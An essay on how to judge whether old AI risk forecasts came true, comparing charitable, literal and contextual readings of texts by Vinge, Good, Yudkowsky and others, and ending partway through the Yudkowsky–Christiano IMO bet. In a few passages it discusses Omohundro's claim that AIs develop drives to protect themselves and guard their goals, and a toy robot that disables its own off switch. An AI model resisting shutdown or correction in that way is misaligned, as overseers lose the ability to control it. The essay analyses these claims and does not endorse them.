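# Charitable, literal and contextual reading in scoring old AI risk texts

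## What is being scored when an old AI risk text is scored?

For decades people have warned that machines more intelligent than their makers might do great harm. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that such machines might end the human era and perhaps the species. From 2000 on, much of this writing came from one small organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and originally the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, it moved from trying to create a friendly AI to trying to reduce the risk of an unfriendly one. Its best-known author is its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Between 1998 and 2002 he published several documents on designing a superhuman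 AI, including *Creating Friendly AI*, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Readers today can compare these texts with real, capable AI systems. Most of those systems are built on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The early authors had no such systems to study and often reasoned about an idealised agent with a *utility function*, a rule *U* that gives every possible outcome a number. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of *U* over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Alignment* is the later word for getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Some of the longest disputes over the old texts are about what MIRI's authors meant by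 their stories of machines that grant wishes badly.

A scorer here is anyone who judges how well the claims in an old AI risk text have held up. Scorers disagree a lot, and much of their disagreement arises before they look at what happened.

### Fixing the claim and checking it

A scorer has to decide what the author claimed and then compare that claim with events. Scorers often take the first step without noticing, because the comparison feels like the whole job.

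In a forecast from outside the risk literature, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned web archive of AI forecasts, marks him wrong because the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown. But his forecast was about performance, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. His advice makes little sense unless the jobs were going to disappear too, so scoring him on employment may be fair. That is still an interpretation of what he said, and the number of radiologists can only test the forecast under that interpretation.

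The same thing happens on a larger scale with datasets of forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) assigned a single "median" year to each of 95 public forecasts of human-level AI. The research group AI Impacts later reworked the list, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows how much judgement this takes. The group removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries that did not seem to be about general AI, added a few forecasts, and ended with 65. Instead of a median, it recorded the earliest year by which the speaker had implied that AI was more likely than not, the latest year at which the speaker had implied that it was less likely than not, or both. It worried, among other things, that Armstrong and Sotala's measure could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though people who use those phrases probably mean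 much the same.

On the trimmed list, the median forecast is 2030 under Armstrong and Sotala's coding and 2037 under the "more likely than not" coding. The means differ by more, 2046 against 2067, but AI Impacts warns that a few extreme outliers drive them. These differences appeared before anyone had compared a forecast with an event. Armstrong had invited this kind of rework. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he offered a copy of the list without his own estimates and urged anyone who recoded it to settle their criteria in advance.

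### What "right" could mean

Armstrong and Sotala count as a prediction anything that constrains what one expects of the future, which lets in a great deal besides dates. They sort AI predictions into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000;
- scenarios, by which they mean conditional claims, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI turns out cheap to run and easy to copy;
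- plans, which amount to the claim that a given method would work if someone tried it;
- "issues and metastatements", which takes in obstacles, impossibility proofs and general claims about how AIs will behave.

The classification comes from members of the group under study (Sotala worked at MIRI, and the Singularity Institute's researchers assembled the database), but it is a sensible start. Its weakness for present purposes is that the last type, which covers a large share of AI risk writing, combines impossibility claims, arguments and thought experiments, which succeed or fail in quite different ways.

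A dated prediction seems the easiest kind to score, because it is right if the event happens in time, but scoring is harder when the prediction gives only a probability. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and Boys Who Cried AI scores him as incorrect. Strictly, though, someone who gives an event a 55% chance has said nothing false if it doesn't happen. It would take a run of such failed predictions to show that he was overconfident.

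A conditional prediction makes a claim about the link between two events. An Elon University database preserves an example from a 1995 *Wired* interview with Vinge: if people ever make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will soon follow. That claim can't be tested until the condition comes true, however much time passes. Scorers sometimes miss this. Boys Who Cried AI includes a 1996 passage in which Yudkowsky describes how fast machines would speed up after reaching human equivalence. The passage gives no calendar date, but Boys Who Cried AI files it under 2021 and marks it incorrect, partly because no human-equivalent AI of the right sort existed by then. If Yudkowsky gave a date elsewhere in the piece, that is the sentence to score.

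One counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible, but going a long time without one doesn't prove the claim. The hard part is working out what the author has ruled out. Armstrong and Sotala discuss a proof by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can outperform the average in every possible circumstance. The proof leaves room for a machine that beats every human in every situation humans ever meet, so although it sounds like bad news for AI, it rules out almost nothing that anyone cared about.

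Arguments are harder to score, because a true conclusion can rest on bad premises and the scorer has to decide which to grade. They also tend to have a weak and a strong version. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI built for a narrow purpose, such as playing chess, would develop "drives" to protect itself, acquire resources and guard its utility function. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split this into a weak claim, that generic AI designs *could* end up with such drives, and a strong claim, that they very likely *would*. They call the weak claim nearly certainly true, but find that the strong one needs extra assumptions, for instance that an AI would gain more by making itself hard to exploit than it would lose by becoming a strict maximiser. They also note that any sequence of decisions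 can be described as maximising *some* utility function, so saying only that an AI will maximise one excludes nothing. A scorer who finds one AI system defending itself has therefore confirmed the weak claim but has little evidence for the strong one.

Thought experiments are the hardest texts to check against events. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written rules that let him answer in Chinese without understanding the language. He granted that a computer might behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing, so no behaviour could prove him wrong. Scoring him as right means judging that the intuition survives scrutiny and supports his conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues still derive three testable predictions from the intuitions around the argument. One is that, other things equal, a project with brain-like components would do better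 than one that only copies the mind's functions.

Stories about the future need similar handling. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, put a fictional woman called Molly into his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and a scorer should not count her nonexistence as an error. Armstrong and colleagues treat the characters' reactions as a claim that real people in that position would respond the same way.

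Armstrong and Sotala offer a rule for this extraction: scorers should neither strengthen nor weaken an argument, whether or not they like it. The rule is hard to keep. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible, because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a statement built to be true exactly when the system cannot prove it). Armstrong and Sotala replace his conclusion with the milder claim that programmers will have to deal with self-reference, which they recommend as more likely to be true. This clearly weakens Lucas's argument, but it suits their purpose, which is to find usable forecasts in old literature whether or not the original author would agree. If someone were scoring Lucas's own record, the change would unfairly favour him.

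### Three ways to read

Scorers settle what a text claimed by one of three rules, usually without naming it.

*Charitable reading* means choosing, among the readings a text allows, the one that makes the text most reasonable or its argument strongest. Philosophers have given substantial reasons for doing this besides politeness.

*Literal reading* means holding an author to the conventional meaning of the printed words, whatever the author intended. Modern forecasters make this workable by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a forecast counts as right or wrong, but old essays almost never have them.

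*Contextual reading* means interpreting a text as an informed reader of its time would have understood the author. How that reader would have understood it is partly a historical question, so scorers can look for evidence.

### Vinge's thirty years

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made "the Singularity" a common term. Vinge presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Its abstract opens: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." It then predicts that the human era will end shortly after that.

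Read literally, Vinge's words require only that the *means* to create superhuman intelligence exist by March 2023, not the intelligence itself. It is unclear how to tell that the means exist before anyone has used them, and Vinge gave no test. Boys Who Cried AI, in its entry *Vernor Vinge*, calls the sentence incorrect because 2023 brought neither superhuman intelligence nor the end of the human era. This verdict is strict but not literal, though harsh readings are often mistaken for literal ones. It looks for superhuman intelligence instead of the means to create it, and it puts a deadline on "shortly after", which has none.

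Popular Science's March 2024 obituary, *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*, gives the opposite verdict on the same sentence, saying that Vinge's visions had "arguably borne out almost to the exact year", given the AI industry's recent advances. That verdict can be defended if "means" covers a technical foundation that others might build on, though the obituarist concedes that many critics think true general intelligence is still out of reach.

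An even more charitable reading could count Vinge's prediction as true before he made it. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so, biological improvement of the brain, and very close links between people and computers. He also remarked that a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A loose enough reading would treat that pairing as the fourth route already achieved, but nobody at the symposium can have taken him to mean that.

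The body of Vinge's essay helps show what readers took him to mean. There he expected "the creation of greater than human intelligence" within thirty years, which goes further than having the means to create it. Charles Platt, an acquaintance, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

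Informed readers noticed that range. In the 1998 collection *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson gave Vinge's view as "probably by 2030". The blog post *How's that Singularity coming along?* (Jed, 2006) quoted both passages and treated 2030 as the more specific claim. Vinge also kept to the range. In a 2003 note included in a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still found it reasonable. In his notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he restated his 1993 forecast as 2005 to 2030 and stood by it. The 2013 reprint omits the abstract, so its readers don't see the sentence that later scorers focus on.

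On this reading, which is the better supported one, the forecast is still open in October 2026. Even a literalist can accept the reason for preferring it, because Vinge gave the range in the same essay expressly to remove an ambiguity. Most scorers who treat 2023 as the deadline have relied only on the abstract. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023) is an exception. It quotes both the abstract and the body but still takes Vinge to mean "around 2023", and it has to make up a definition of "human era" to go any further.

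Context does not resolve every ambiguity. In the 1998 collection, the philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that authors used "the singularity" for at least three different things: a near-vertical rise in the pace of progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. He could not tell which of these Vinge meant to include in the definition. If only one of them has happened by 2030, scorers will again disagree about which ones the definition includes.

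### Why anyone keeps score

People usually go back to a 1993 essay to work out whom to believe now, not just to be fair to its author. Armstrong and colleagues observe that the arguments for AI being extremely dangerous are themselves predictions, so the public has a stake in how reliable such predictions are. They use Kurzweil's record to advise readers to give more weight to his model of exponential trends in computing than to his personal judgement. They also assess a sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and find his 1965 attack on AI research very prescient about the difficulties but overconfident about the limits.

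Boys Who Cried AI has 34 entries, of which 20 are closed and all marked incorrect. Several of the 14 open entries belong to people who run leading AI companies today, among them Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. A collection without a single success cannot give anyone's hit rate, though visitors will naturally carry the verdict on the closed entries over to the open ones. At least one of the incorrect verdicts also depends on how the compilers defined the claim. By Vinge's own dates, his entry should stay open until the end of 2030.

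## What does reading charitably ask of a scorer?

People who ask for a charitable reading usually mean something like good manners. The philosophers who first wrote about a "principle of charity" were asking how anyone works out what another person means. Teachers of argument later used the name for a rule about criticising fairly, and people on internet forums then adopted it too. A scorer who appeals to charity could mean any of these, and only some help decide whether a forecast came true.

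### From Wilson to Davidson

A doctoral thesis by Siantonas (2023) traces the principle of charity through four philosophers: N. L. Wilson, W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson and Richard Grandy. In 1959, Wilson proposed that the person a speaker means by a name is the one who makes the most of the speaker's statements true. Suppose someone says that Turing broke German codes, described an imitation game for machines and won a Nobel Prize. Alan Turing fits two of the three statements and nobody else fits as many, so by Wilson's rule the speaker means him and is wrong about the prize.

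In 1960, Quine imagined a translator facing a completely unknown language, with only what its speakers do and what happens around them to go on. He argued that no single translation would be uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. But he also thought that a translation which makes people sound absurd is probably a bad one, because beyond a certain point the speakers are less likely to be silly than the translator is to have misunderstood them. The same goes for people who share a language. If you ask a friend whether she enjoyed a party and she says "yes and no", you assume that she took the question in two senses, not that she contradicted herself.

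If an old text seems to contain a mistake that its author would obviously have caught, the scorer has probably misunderstood a term. But this inference only works for mistakes that an intelligent person would be unlikely to make, and most failed forecasts are not mistakes of that kind.

Davidson's paper "Radical Interpretation" (1973) made a much stronger claim, that nobody can understand anyone else without charity. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), goes through the argument with Davidson's own example of Kurt, a German speaker who says "Es regnet". It runs roughly like this:

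1. An interpreter who knows no German can see when Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" as true, and she can see the weather.
2. Whether Kurt accepts the sentence depends on two things that she can't see: what it means and what he believes. If he accepts it on a dry day, he may be wrong about the weather, or the sentence may not be about rain.
3. She can't work out his beliefs first, because her best evidence for them is what he says, and she doesn't yet know what his words mean. She can't work out the meanings first either, because she would need to know which beliefs he is expressing.
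4. So she holds belief fixed and solves for meaning. She assumes that German speakers are mostly right about plain matters, by her own view of what is right. If they accept "Es regnet" when it is raining near them and not otherwise, she takes it to mean that it is raining.
5. Later evidence can overturn this. Once she has interpreted many sentences, she can go back and decide that Kurt was simply mistaken last Tuesday.

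The last step matters because critics have accused Davidson of making error impossible to detect. Some cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments found systematic mistakes in ordinary reasoning. Davidson answered that "disagreement and agreement alike are intelligible only against a background of massive agreement", and he wrote in 1974 that charity in this sense is "forced on us". A scorer who says an author was wrong about when machines would outthink people must already agree with the author about what machines, people and years are.

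But this gives very little support to a scorer who wants to read one disputed forecast as true. Before reaching the disputed sentence, a scorer who reads English already has all the background agreement that Davidson requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides his charity into coherence, roughly the assumption that a speaker's beliefs fit together, and correspondence, the assumption that they mostly fit the world. Correspondence is plausible for Kurt because he is standing in the rain, but someone writing in 1993 could not observe 2023.

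### Grandy and the explicable mistake

Grandy's alternative, also from 1973, is the *principle of humanity*. As Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy* summarizes it, an interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires connect with each other and with reality in some way, and should attribute to the speaker the attitudes she thinks she would have had in the speaker's place.

Grandy's approach gives a different answer from charity when a mistake is easy to explain. Suppose a traveller reads last year's timetable and says that the train leaves at 9:00. The passenger train now leaves at 9:30, but a freight train leaves at 9:00. An interpreter who only wanted to maximise true beliefs would have some reason to think the traveller meant the freight train. Grandy's interpreter asks what she herself would have believed after reading that timetable, and concludes that the traveller has an ordinary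 false belief about the passenger train. The two philosophers differ less than this example suggests, since Davidson also allowed for "explicable error", but Grandy puts explanation first, which is the right order for a scorer.

In 2016, Hinton forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Someone who had watched neural networks get better at recognising images could easily have believed this, so a scorer following Grandy can find the belief reasonable and still mark it wrong, without looking for a sense in which it came true.

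### The strongest version of an argument

In argument analysis, the reader already understands the words, and charity becomes advice about how to criticize an argument. In his 1976 account, which Lewiński treats as the classic one, Michael Scriven tells readers to look for the best interpretation of a passage even where strict grammar would let them "shoot the writer down". One reason is fairness. Another is that an author can often repair a badly worded argument with a small change, after which the criticism no longer applies. According to Govier, in *On Adler On Charity*, Jonathan Adler justified the principle on the grounds that it should help people find out whether a conclusion is correct, and that this matters more than winning.

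These are good reasons for examining the best version of an argument, but they don't show that the author held it. Ralph Johnson objected that a critic who mends obviously bad reasoning has stopped analysing the argument and begun constructing it. He put it as "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" Trudy Govier's limit on charity suits scorers well. A reader first attends to the actual words, including qualifications and irony, and uses charity only to choose among readings that the words support about equally.

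The meaning of "strongest" is also unclear. Adler took it to mean the more extreme claim, because an extreme claim faces a harder test. Others take it to mean the claim that is easiest to defend. Lewiński shows that even this second meaning can be understood in two ways, using the argument "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means someone who has lied once, the premise is easy to defend but the argument is weak. If it means a habitual liar, the argument is much better but the premise needs more evidence.

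Omohundro's claim about AI "drives" also has a weak version, that AIs could have them, and a strong version, that they would. The weak version is easier to defend but gives much less reason to expect trouble. A scorer who marks the weak version as correct can't then give Omohundro credit for a warning that depends on the strong one.

### Steelmen and restatements

People discussing AI risk online call this practice *steelmanning*, a reversal of "straw man". To steelman an argument is to build its strongest version, whether or not anyone holds it. The *Ideological Turing Test* instead requires stating a view as persuasively as its own supporters could. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* explains that Bryan Caplan named it after the test in which a machine tries to pass for a person. A scorer can use a simpler version, restating a view so that its holder accepts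 the restatement.

Many people don't distinguish between restating an argument in a way its author would approve of and restating it in its strongest form. The University of Idaho's *Expanded Notes on Charity*, written for students, recommends charity both because the other person is more likely to approve of your restatement and because it is better to criticise an argument in its strongest form. But an author may reject the strongest form of their own argument.

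Rob Bensinger, who has worked for MIRI, used this difference to argue against charity in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He argues that people use "charity" to mean being friendly, describing someone's view accurately or improving it, which obscures which of these they are doing. He treats what a person believes as a factual question, and says that favoring an interpretation because it is more reasonable answers a different question and makes it harder to notice when the person was wrong. He also complains that "you're being uncharitable" lets people dismiss any criticism that makes their view sound absurd, without offering a better reading. He still supports trying to avoid an unfairly negative picture of opponents, and using steelmanning occasionally as an aid to thought.

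Bensinger quotes two allies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Yudkowsky said that it is false to pretend people have a good argument when they don't. By his own principle, defenders of Yudkowsky's early writing can't defend a weak passage by writing a better one for him.

A commenter replying to Bensinger's post defended steelmanning in philosophy papers. The commenter mainly wants to know which conclusions are correct, and argues that if a published argument is bad but a similar one is good, a critic should notice the good one. That seems right, and it is compatible with Bensinger's main point. Someone deciding today whether AI is dangerous should look at the best available arguments, whoever thought of them, but a scorer reading a text from 2001 has to stick to the arguments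 in it.

The restatement test is better suited to scoring, but it has limits too. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge are dead, so they can't approve a restatement. Living authors may approve one too readily. Lewiński imagines an arguer who makes an ambiguous claim, gets into difficulty and improvises a vague clarification. A bystander then offers a much better version, and the arguer says that's what she had been trying to say. She may be sincere, but her agreement is poor evidence of what she meant at the start. The problem is worse with old forecasts, because the author also knows what happened next.

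### Charity to whom?

Disputes over old texts have at least two sides, and Lewiński argues that charity to one is often unfair to the other. In his example, a student says that the weekend wasn't so bad because "some of us" got into a sold-out concert. A friend suspects that it was a disaster. If "some" means at least one, as logicians use it, the student's premise is true even if only one person got in. In ordinary conversation "some" suggests three or more, and then the friend may have a good objection. An analyst who accepts the first meaning turns the friend's criticism into a straw man, but one who accepts the second may hold the student to more than he meant. Lewiński calls this the "paradox of charity", because the analyst can't give both of them the benefit of the doubt over the same word.

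His solution depends on the setting. Analysts should first look for a meaning that the text settles or that both sides can accept. If doubt remains, they should favour the person making the claim in cooperative settings, such as a classroom, and the person challenging it in critical ones, such as peer review. In a criminal trial the prosecutor makes the claim, so the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. He has little sympathy for vague claimants, who can convey a strong message and then fall back on a weaker one when challenged. (Whether such a move is a retreat or an honest clarification needs separate evidence.)

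Scoring an author's reliability is closer to a trial than to a classroom, but the scorer is often the one making the claim. Someone who says "Vinge was right, so listen to people like him" has a claim to prove, and so does someone who says "Vinge was wrong, so ignore them." If Lewiński's rule applies to both, neither can use an ambiguous passage as evidence, and the scorer should leave it out of the tally.

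### Making past authors agree with us

Melamed (2013), in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*, thinks that charity has damaged the history of philosophy. He says that when a great philosopher wrote something we find unacceptable, we can't believe that such a thinker meant it, so we attribute something else to him, sometimes nearly the opposite.

His clearest example is Jonathan Bennett, a distinguished Spinoza scholar. In 1984 Bennett argued that Spinoza's "modes" should not be understood as tropes (particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one apple), because he thought tropes were nonsense. By 2001 he had decided that tropes were fine, and he argued that the modes were tropes, although Spinoza's text, which dates from 1677, had not changed.

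Melamed makes three objections to this way of reading. "Common sense" is less widely shared than charitable readers suppose. Charity also keeps them from understanding authors from distant times and cultures, whose assumptions may differ greatly from their own. And it wastes the best thing old philosophy offers, a well-argued challenge to what we already believe.

Melamed also attacks a habit that scorers share, praising past thinkers because later science agrees with them. Leibniz held that space and time are relative, and some readers say that Einstein vindicated him. But Leibniz had different reasons, and he didn't believe in an upper limit to velocity. Melamed compares this with Gettier cases, in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. An AI forecast can come true in the same way, so a scorer may mark the prediction correct, but the result doesn't vindicate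 the argument behind it.

The best reply to Melamed starts from his own view that past philosophers are valuable as a source of "justified, *wrong*, beliefs". To find such a belief, a reader has to reconstruct the author's reasons with some sympathy and see how they could have persuaded an intelligent person. This charity about reasons doesn't require the conclusion to be true. The historian of philosophy Peter Adamson recommends a similar rule, which is to assume that a text makes sense unless there are fairly strong reasons to doubt it. Eric Schwitzgebel quotes this rule in *Against Charity in the History of Philosophy* (2017) and objects to it, though he says that almost every historian of philosophy he knows recommends charity. Even Adamson's modest rule could give a confused author credit for clear thinking. But a text can make sense and still be wrong, so a reader can follow the rule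 without agreeing with the text.

Melamed allows charity mainly where a text explicitly contradicts itself. Even then, he wants readers to first consider whether the author changed their mind while writing or never resolved the question.

### Choosing a reading after the event

Bennett changed his reading of Spinoza when his own opinion changed. A scorer who reads charitably after the event is in a worse position, because the facts that decide whether the forecast was right also influence what the scorer takes it to have said. Davidson's interpreter reads speakers as right by her own view of what is right. In scoring, that view includes the outcome, so making the author as right as possible means choosing whichever reading came true.

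To calculate the size of the effect, suppose a forecast leaves open all three of Bostrom's senses of "the singularity", and each has an independent 40% chance of coming true by the deadline.

Suppose a forecast has three readings, each with an independent 40% chance of coming true, and three scorers judge it against the same events. A scorer who fixes one reading in advance will mark the forecast right 40% of the time. A generous scorer who waits and takes the most favourable reading will mark it wrong only if all three fail. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so this scorer marks the forecast right 78.4% of the time. A hostile scorer who takes the least favourable reading will mark it right only if all three come true, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%, of the time.

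| Admissible readings | One reading fixed in advance | Most favourable, chosen afterwards | Least favourable, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 64% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 78.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 40% | 92.2% | 1.0% |

A generous scorer rewards vagueness. An author who wrote one clear sentence has a 40% chance of being marked right, while an equally good forecaster whose sentence could mean five things has a 92.2% chance. A hostile scorer is just as unfair to vague authors.

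Real readings of a sentence are rarely independent. If the three senses always came true together, every scorer would report 40% and the choice wouldn't matter. Sometimes one reading entails another, as creating superhuman intelligence entails having the means to create it. A generous scorer will then always grade the weaker claim.

Extreme readings do have one good use, which is to test whether a verdict holds up. Compare a good forecaster, whose readings each have a 60% chance of coming true, with a poor one, whose readings each have a 20% chance. If the scorer fixes one reading in advance, the poor forecaster is twice as likely to fail on it (80% against 40%). The poor forecaster is eight times as likely to fail on all three readings (51.2% against 6.4%). Failure on even the kindest reading is therefore strong evidence of a poor forecaster. Success on even the harshest reading is stronger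 evidence of a good one, since the good forecaster manages it 21.6% of the time and the poor one 0.8%.

### Reasonable when written

The defence of charity in scoring is that, without considering the outcome, a scorer can choose the reading that was most reasonable given the evidence and arguments available when the author wrote the text. In the example above, a reading chosen this way has a 40% chance of success, the same as any other reading fixed in advance.

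This kind of charity still favours the author a little, because cautious claims tend to be more reasonable than bold ones. Suppose that the three readings have independent chances of 60%, 40% and 20% of coming true. A scorer who looks for the most reasonable reading will often settle on the first, which makes the author right 60% of the time. If the scorer instead waited for the results and chose a reading that had come true, the author would be right 80.8% of the time. The scorer can correct for the remaining advantage by giving less credit for safe predictions.

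It is hard to keep the outcome from influencing the reading, since anyone scoring an AI forecast today knows a good deal about how AI has developed. It helps to write down the chosen reading, with reasons, before checking it against events, much as Armstrong asked of anyone recoding his list of forecasts. Reactions from the time can also help, though using them is a form of contextual reading, which the historian Quentin Skinner defended.

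The author's own argument is a better guide to what was "reasonable when written" than what most experts thought at the time. Vinge was trying to tell people something that most of them didn't believe, and a scorer who trims Vinge's forecast to fit the opinion of 1993 repeats the mistake that Melamed describes. Vinge's essay is clear about its deadline, so a charitable reading isn't needed there. It is more useful for Bostrom's question about which "singularity" Vinge was predicting. All four routes Vinge listed lead to superhuman intelligence, so his reasons best support a forecast that superhuman intelligence will arrive. A scorer can adopt that reading now, more than four years before the end of 2030.

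## What does holding authors to their literal words involve?

A literal scorer holds authors to the conventional meaning of their words. The aim is to avoid having to decide which reading of a forecast was the most reasonable, as a charitable scorer must, because two honest scorers can decide that differently.

### The case for it

The main attraction of the rule is that it doesn't depend on whether the scorer likes the author. An admirer of Vinge and a critic of his would judge the same sentence. The rule also applies equally to people who warned about AI and people who said it would never work.

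Literal scoring also lets anyone with the text and the facts check a verdict, and anyone who disputes it has to point to specific words. Reading literally sometimes helps the author. In the abstract of his essay, for example, Vinge predicted only that we would have the "means" to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, not that it would exist by then.

Literal reading also prevents authors and critics from switching to a more convenient meaning after the results are known, if the words have one conventional meaning. Forecasters who know this have a good reason to write clearly.

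But it also gives forecasters a reason to write things that are hard to get wrong.

### What the words leave unsaid

In lectures he gave in 1967, the philosopher H. P. Grice explained how people communicate more than their words mean. In one of his examples, a driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. She has *said* only that the garage is there, but she has *implied* that, as far as she knows, it is open and sells petrol. The driver works this out by assuming that she is trying to help, since a closed garage would be no use to him.

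Grice noticed that a speaker can cancel an implication of this kind without contradiction. The passer-by could add "but it may be shut on Sundays", whereas adding "but there is no garage round the corner" would take back what she said.

This test helps with Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. He could have added that hospitals would keep employing just as many radiologists without contradicting his forecast about performance, though the advice would then have been baffling. So he implied the claim about jobs but didn't state it. A strictly literal scorer can't mark him wrong by counting radiologists, though most people who heard him probably thought he was talking about jobs.

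Literal scoring also handles the word "could" badly. Someone who writes that AI could wipe out humanity says only that this is possible. Readers assume the author thinks the chance is large enough to act on, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention it. A literal scorer has to ignore that implication and grade a claim that almost nothing could refute. Sceptics benefit in the same way when they write that AI "need not" be dangerous. In both cases the scorer misses most of what the author meant.

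Readers have to interpret even what an author literally says. In Grice's example, "He was in the grip of a vice", a reader has to know who "he" is, what time the speaker means, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. "Human-level AI" is at least as ambiguous, and a dictionary can't resolve the ambiguity.

### Texts with no forecast in them

Much early writing on AI risk contains nothing for a literal scorer to grade. For example, MIRI's later parable of an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron is, read literally, about a broom that never existed. Calling the story false for that reason would be silly, and it can't come true either.

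Toy problems, by contrast, do contain claims. Suppose an author describes a robot whose only goal is to earn a point for each crate it moves, and shows that it would disable its own off switch if it could. The author deduced this from made-up rules, so a scorer can check the deduction for mistakes, but no event will refute it. It becomes a forecast only if someone adds that real machines will resemble the robot, which the author may or may not have said.

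An undated warning that machines will one day escape human control can come true, but it can't be shown false by a date passing, so scorers who grade such warnings can only record successes or "not yet". It is worse to set a deadline that the author didn't give, as Boys Who Cried AI did with Yudkowsky's 1996 passage.

A literal reading should score all these texts as "no forecast" rather than as failed forecasts. Literal reading also means that an author who wrote fifty pages of argument and one careless date is scored only on the date.

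### Literal reading with safeguards

People who run forecasting contests know that ordinary sentences can be read in more than one way, so they do much of the interpreting before anyone forecasts. Decision analysts use the *clairvoyance test* for this. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but refused to make any judgement calls, could answer it without asking what it means. "Will this named index close above 5,000 on 31 December?" passes, or nearly does, while "Will AI be dangerous by 2030?" clearly fails.

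Question writers try to pass the test with detailed resolution criteria, usually including fine print for awkward cases. For example, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, required the AI to work within the human contestants' time limits but let it write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. Reliable publications also had to report the result within a month of the contest.

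Written terms can't cover every case, so it helps to agree on a judge. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that took most of its conditions from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus but left one out. The two bettors agreed that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would settle any dispute.

Metaculus excludes two kinds of question from forecasters' scores. It resolves a question as *ambiguous* when nobody can establish the facts, and it *annuls* a question when the facts are clear but the question was badly specified or one of its key assumptions has failed.

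Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a case of this in its analysis of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments for 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from "medium" to "high", and the median forecast was a 40% chance. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its list of risk categories. A very literal judge could have answered No, because the rating had not gone up, but the organisers left the question unscored. That seems right, because forecasters had been estimating how persuasive AI would become, not whether OpenAI would change its risk categories.

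People can misread even a carefully worded question. The same survey asked for the *annualized* revenue of three AI companies at the end of 2025, meaning their current rate of income scaled up to a year. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly had annualized revenue in mind, two clearly meant revenue for the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell. At least two people therefore seem to have answered the wrong question, though Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the error in the forecasts.

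### Odds on a mathematics contest

In late 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about how suddenly AI would transform the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected a much more sudden change. Both views allow for many ordinary years first, so they looked for disagreements about things that would happen sooner. One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six hard problems, worth seven points each.

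Yudkowsky first said, loosely, that he "would not be surprised at all" if an AI met the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. This is a public challenge to build an AI that wins an IMO gold medal. Read literally, his remark describes his feelings. When someone pointed out that the Metaculus forecast for the challenge being met by 2025 was about 8%, he put his probability at 16% or more. He then noticed that the challenge required the AI's makers to release it as open source before the contest. He called this a foolish obstacle and restated his forecast as more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

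Christiano began with 4% for a gold medal. He then went through ten past contests and found that an AI could win gold in some years while skipping the hardest problems. He raised his figure for gold to 8% and kept the 4% for something harder. In February 2022 he set out the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022):

- **Gold medal.** An AI built before the contest is able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the challenge's time limits. He put himself below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.
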